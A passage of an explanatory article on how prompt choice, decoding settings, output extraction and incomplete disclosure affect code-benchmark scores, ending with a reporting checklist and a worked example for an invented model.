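Output handling probably matters as well. Wen and colleagues wrote a program that repairs indentation, removes extra functions and adds missing imports without changing the code's logic. With these repairs, six of the ten models exceeded their published scores, and the average rose to about 102% of the published figure. The repairs may have corrected some faults that the original evaluations counted as failures, so they don't prove that extraction caused the gap. Researchers could find out which explanation is right if they had the original prompts, settings and answers.

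### What researchers disclose

Code benchmarks often omit the prompts and settings behind their scores. *Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that 38.2% did not disclose their prompts. Only about half gave settings such as the temperature, and only 33.4% had repeated their evaluations. Of 30 prominent or recent benchmarks examined more closely, 23 had not checked whether their prompts were well designed. More benchmarks now publish their materials, but the field is growing so quickly that the number with serious gaps is also rising.

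Security research has similar problems. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged that 23 certainly, probably or partly had a problem with prompt sensitivity, either because one prompt served every model or because the prompt was too vague for the task. Only five of the 23 discussed it. In 53 of the 72, readers couldn't identify the exact model, which can matter as much as the prompt. When Evertz and colleagues ran three versions of GPT-4 on the same hate-speech test, accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 88.7%.

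Model developers' own reports have also left out prompt details. Mizrahi and colleagues list the reports for GPT-4, Gemini, PaLM and the first Llama among the works that did not disclose their instruction templates, though they note that secrecy can have a legitimate purpose, such as keeping test material out of training data. Biderman and colleagues found no mention of the lettered format for science questions in the Mistral and Llama reports, but inferred from the scores that both had used it. These examples are from 2024 or earlier.

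Disclosure also has to include the date. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how consistently eight open models extract rules from a prompt. Within ten weeks, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight, so nobody can repeat the study as described. Sarkar had saved most of the raw outputs, so the ranking could still be rechecked by resampling the test prompts. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but the first-placed model stayed first in only 68%. Two reasonable rules for merging repeated measurements changed the results of four models.

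### One prompt for every model, or each developer's own?

A fixed prompt gives every model the same information and prevents one developer from gaining an advantage by searching longer for a good prompt. It can still be unfair, because models learn different formats in training. Evertz and colleagues therefore count a fixed prompt as a potential flaw. People can also train models to fit a popular fixed format. Biderman and colleagues describe people who trained models to match the separators that a leaderboard's software used.

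Testing each model with its developer's recommended prompt comes closer to what customers will experience and makes it less likely that an unfamiliar format hides the model's ability. But developers put different amounts of effort into their prompts and may have tuned them on the benchmark. A recommended prompt might also contain advice about edge cases that the other models never receive. The comparison then measures the developers' prompt writing as well as their models.

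The evaluation library lm-eval, which Biderman and colleagues maintain, defaults to the procedure that model developers use, if they agree on one. If they don't, it follows the benchmark's official code, or failing that, the procedure other evaluators commonly use. The developers' procedure comes first partly because developers are hard to influence and outsiders can't always rerun their models. Using it makes new scores comparable with old ones but doesn't ensure that the procedure is fair.

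Separating format from content resolves much of the conflict. Every chat model should get its own markers for the start and end of messages, because the wrong markers mostly test tolerance of formatting errors. For the main comparison, I would keep the task description, advice and examples the same for all models, then add a second comparison using each model's recommended prompt. If the same model wins both, the choice of prompt hardly matters. If the order changes, the report should include both results, and neither supports a general ranking. In a comparison of best scores, every model should also get the same number of candidate prompts and the same separate set of problems for choosing among them.

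### What to report

No settled standard exists yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment as a draft until March 2026, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. Each item below would prevent a failure that has already occurred or that follows from the calculations above.

| What to state | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The full text of every message, including the system prompt, examples and any edits to the task | Readers mistake missing requirements for missing skill. GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4% on SWE-bench Pro without the requirements and interfaces |
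| Whether the prompt mentions what the tests look for | Readers mistake default behaviour for ability, as with GPT-5.6-Sol's two security scores |
| The exact model version and the date | A later run under the same name gives another result. GPT-4o scored 6.5 points lower for Rudyk and colleagues than in the original study |
| Temperature, number of attempts, token limit and reasoning setting | Readers credit a prompt with the effect of decoding, which moved WizardCoder by nearly 12 points |
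| The harness, its extraction rule, and the number of answers that were cut off or contained no usable code | A formatting fault looks like bad programming. Llama 3 scored 0% or 17.9% on the same answers |
| The default score, and the average and spread over a published set of prompts | One model's best score ends up next to another's default |
| The number of prompts tried, and the problems used to choose among them | Luck looks like a better prompt, by up to 3.8 points in the example with twelve |
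| Confidence intervals, repeated runs, and the problems gained and lost between prompts | Readers can't tell an effect from noise. Identical runs of one agent can differ by 6 points |
| The plan made before the experiment, and any departures from it | A pattern found afterwards passes for a prediction |
| All raw answers and test results | Nobody can find the cause of an odd score, such as o3-mini's 59.8% |

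For coding agents, the report should also give the cost per solved task and the text of any instruction files, because the harness increases the cost and adds text to the prompt.

Here is a completed example for an invented Model A:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model A, version of October 14, 2026, tested November 3 to 5 through the developer's API |
| Benchmark | HumanEval+, all 164 problems, unedited; the prompt does not mention the hidden tests |
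| Default prompt | No system prompt. "Complete this Python function. Return the whole function in one code block." Then the signature and docstring |
| Settings | Temperature 0, one attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens, reasoning off |
| Extraction | Own harness, version 1.2. It runs the last code block that defines the function and restores the prompt's import lines. No answers cut off; two without code, counted as failures |
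| Default score | 138 solved (84.1%, 95% interval 78.6% to 89.7%). Two repeat runs solved 137 and 139 |
| Twelve prompts with the same requirements | Average 83.0%, spread 1.7 points, lowest 79.9%, highest 86.0% |
| Chosen prompt | Best of the twelve on 200 MBPP+ problems. On HumanEval+ it solved 139 (84.8%), with 9 problems gained and 8 lost against the default |
| Comparison | Model B solved 133 under the same default prompt and 140 under its developer's recommended prompt. Model A's developer recommends none. No ranking claimed |
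| Plan | Default prompt, all twelve prompts and the main comparison registered on October 28. No departures |
| Files | All prompts, answers and test results published |

If any two of the twelve prompts gave different results on an average of 16 problems, chance alone would produce a spread of √(16/2), or 2.8 problems. That is 1.7 points, which matches the measured spread. The highest of the twelve scores would then be expected to be about 83.0 + 1.63 × 1.7 = 85.8%, so the observed high of 86.0% would not be evidence of a better prompt. A leaderboard with room for one line could print "84.1% with the default prompt; average 83.0% over 12 prompts, spread 1.7 points".
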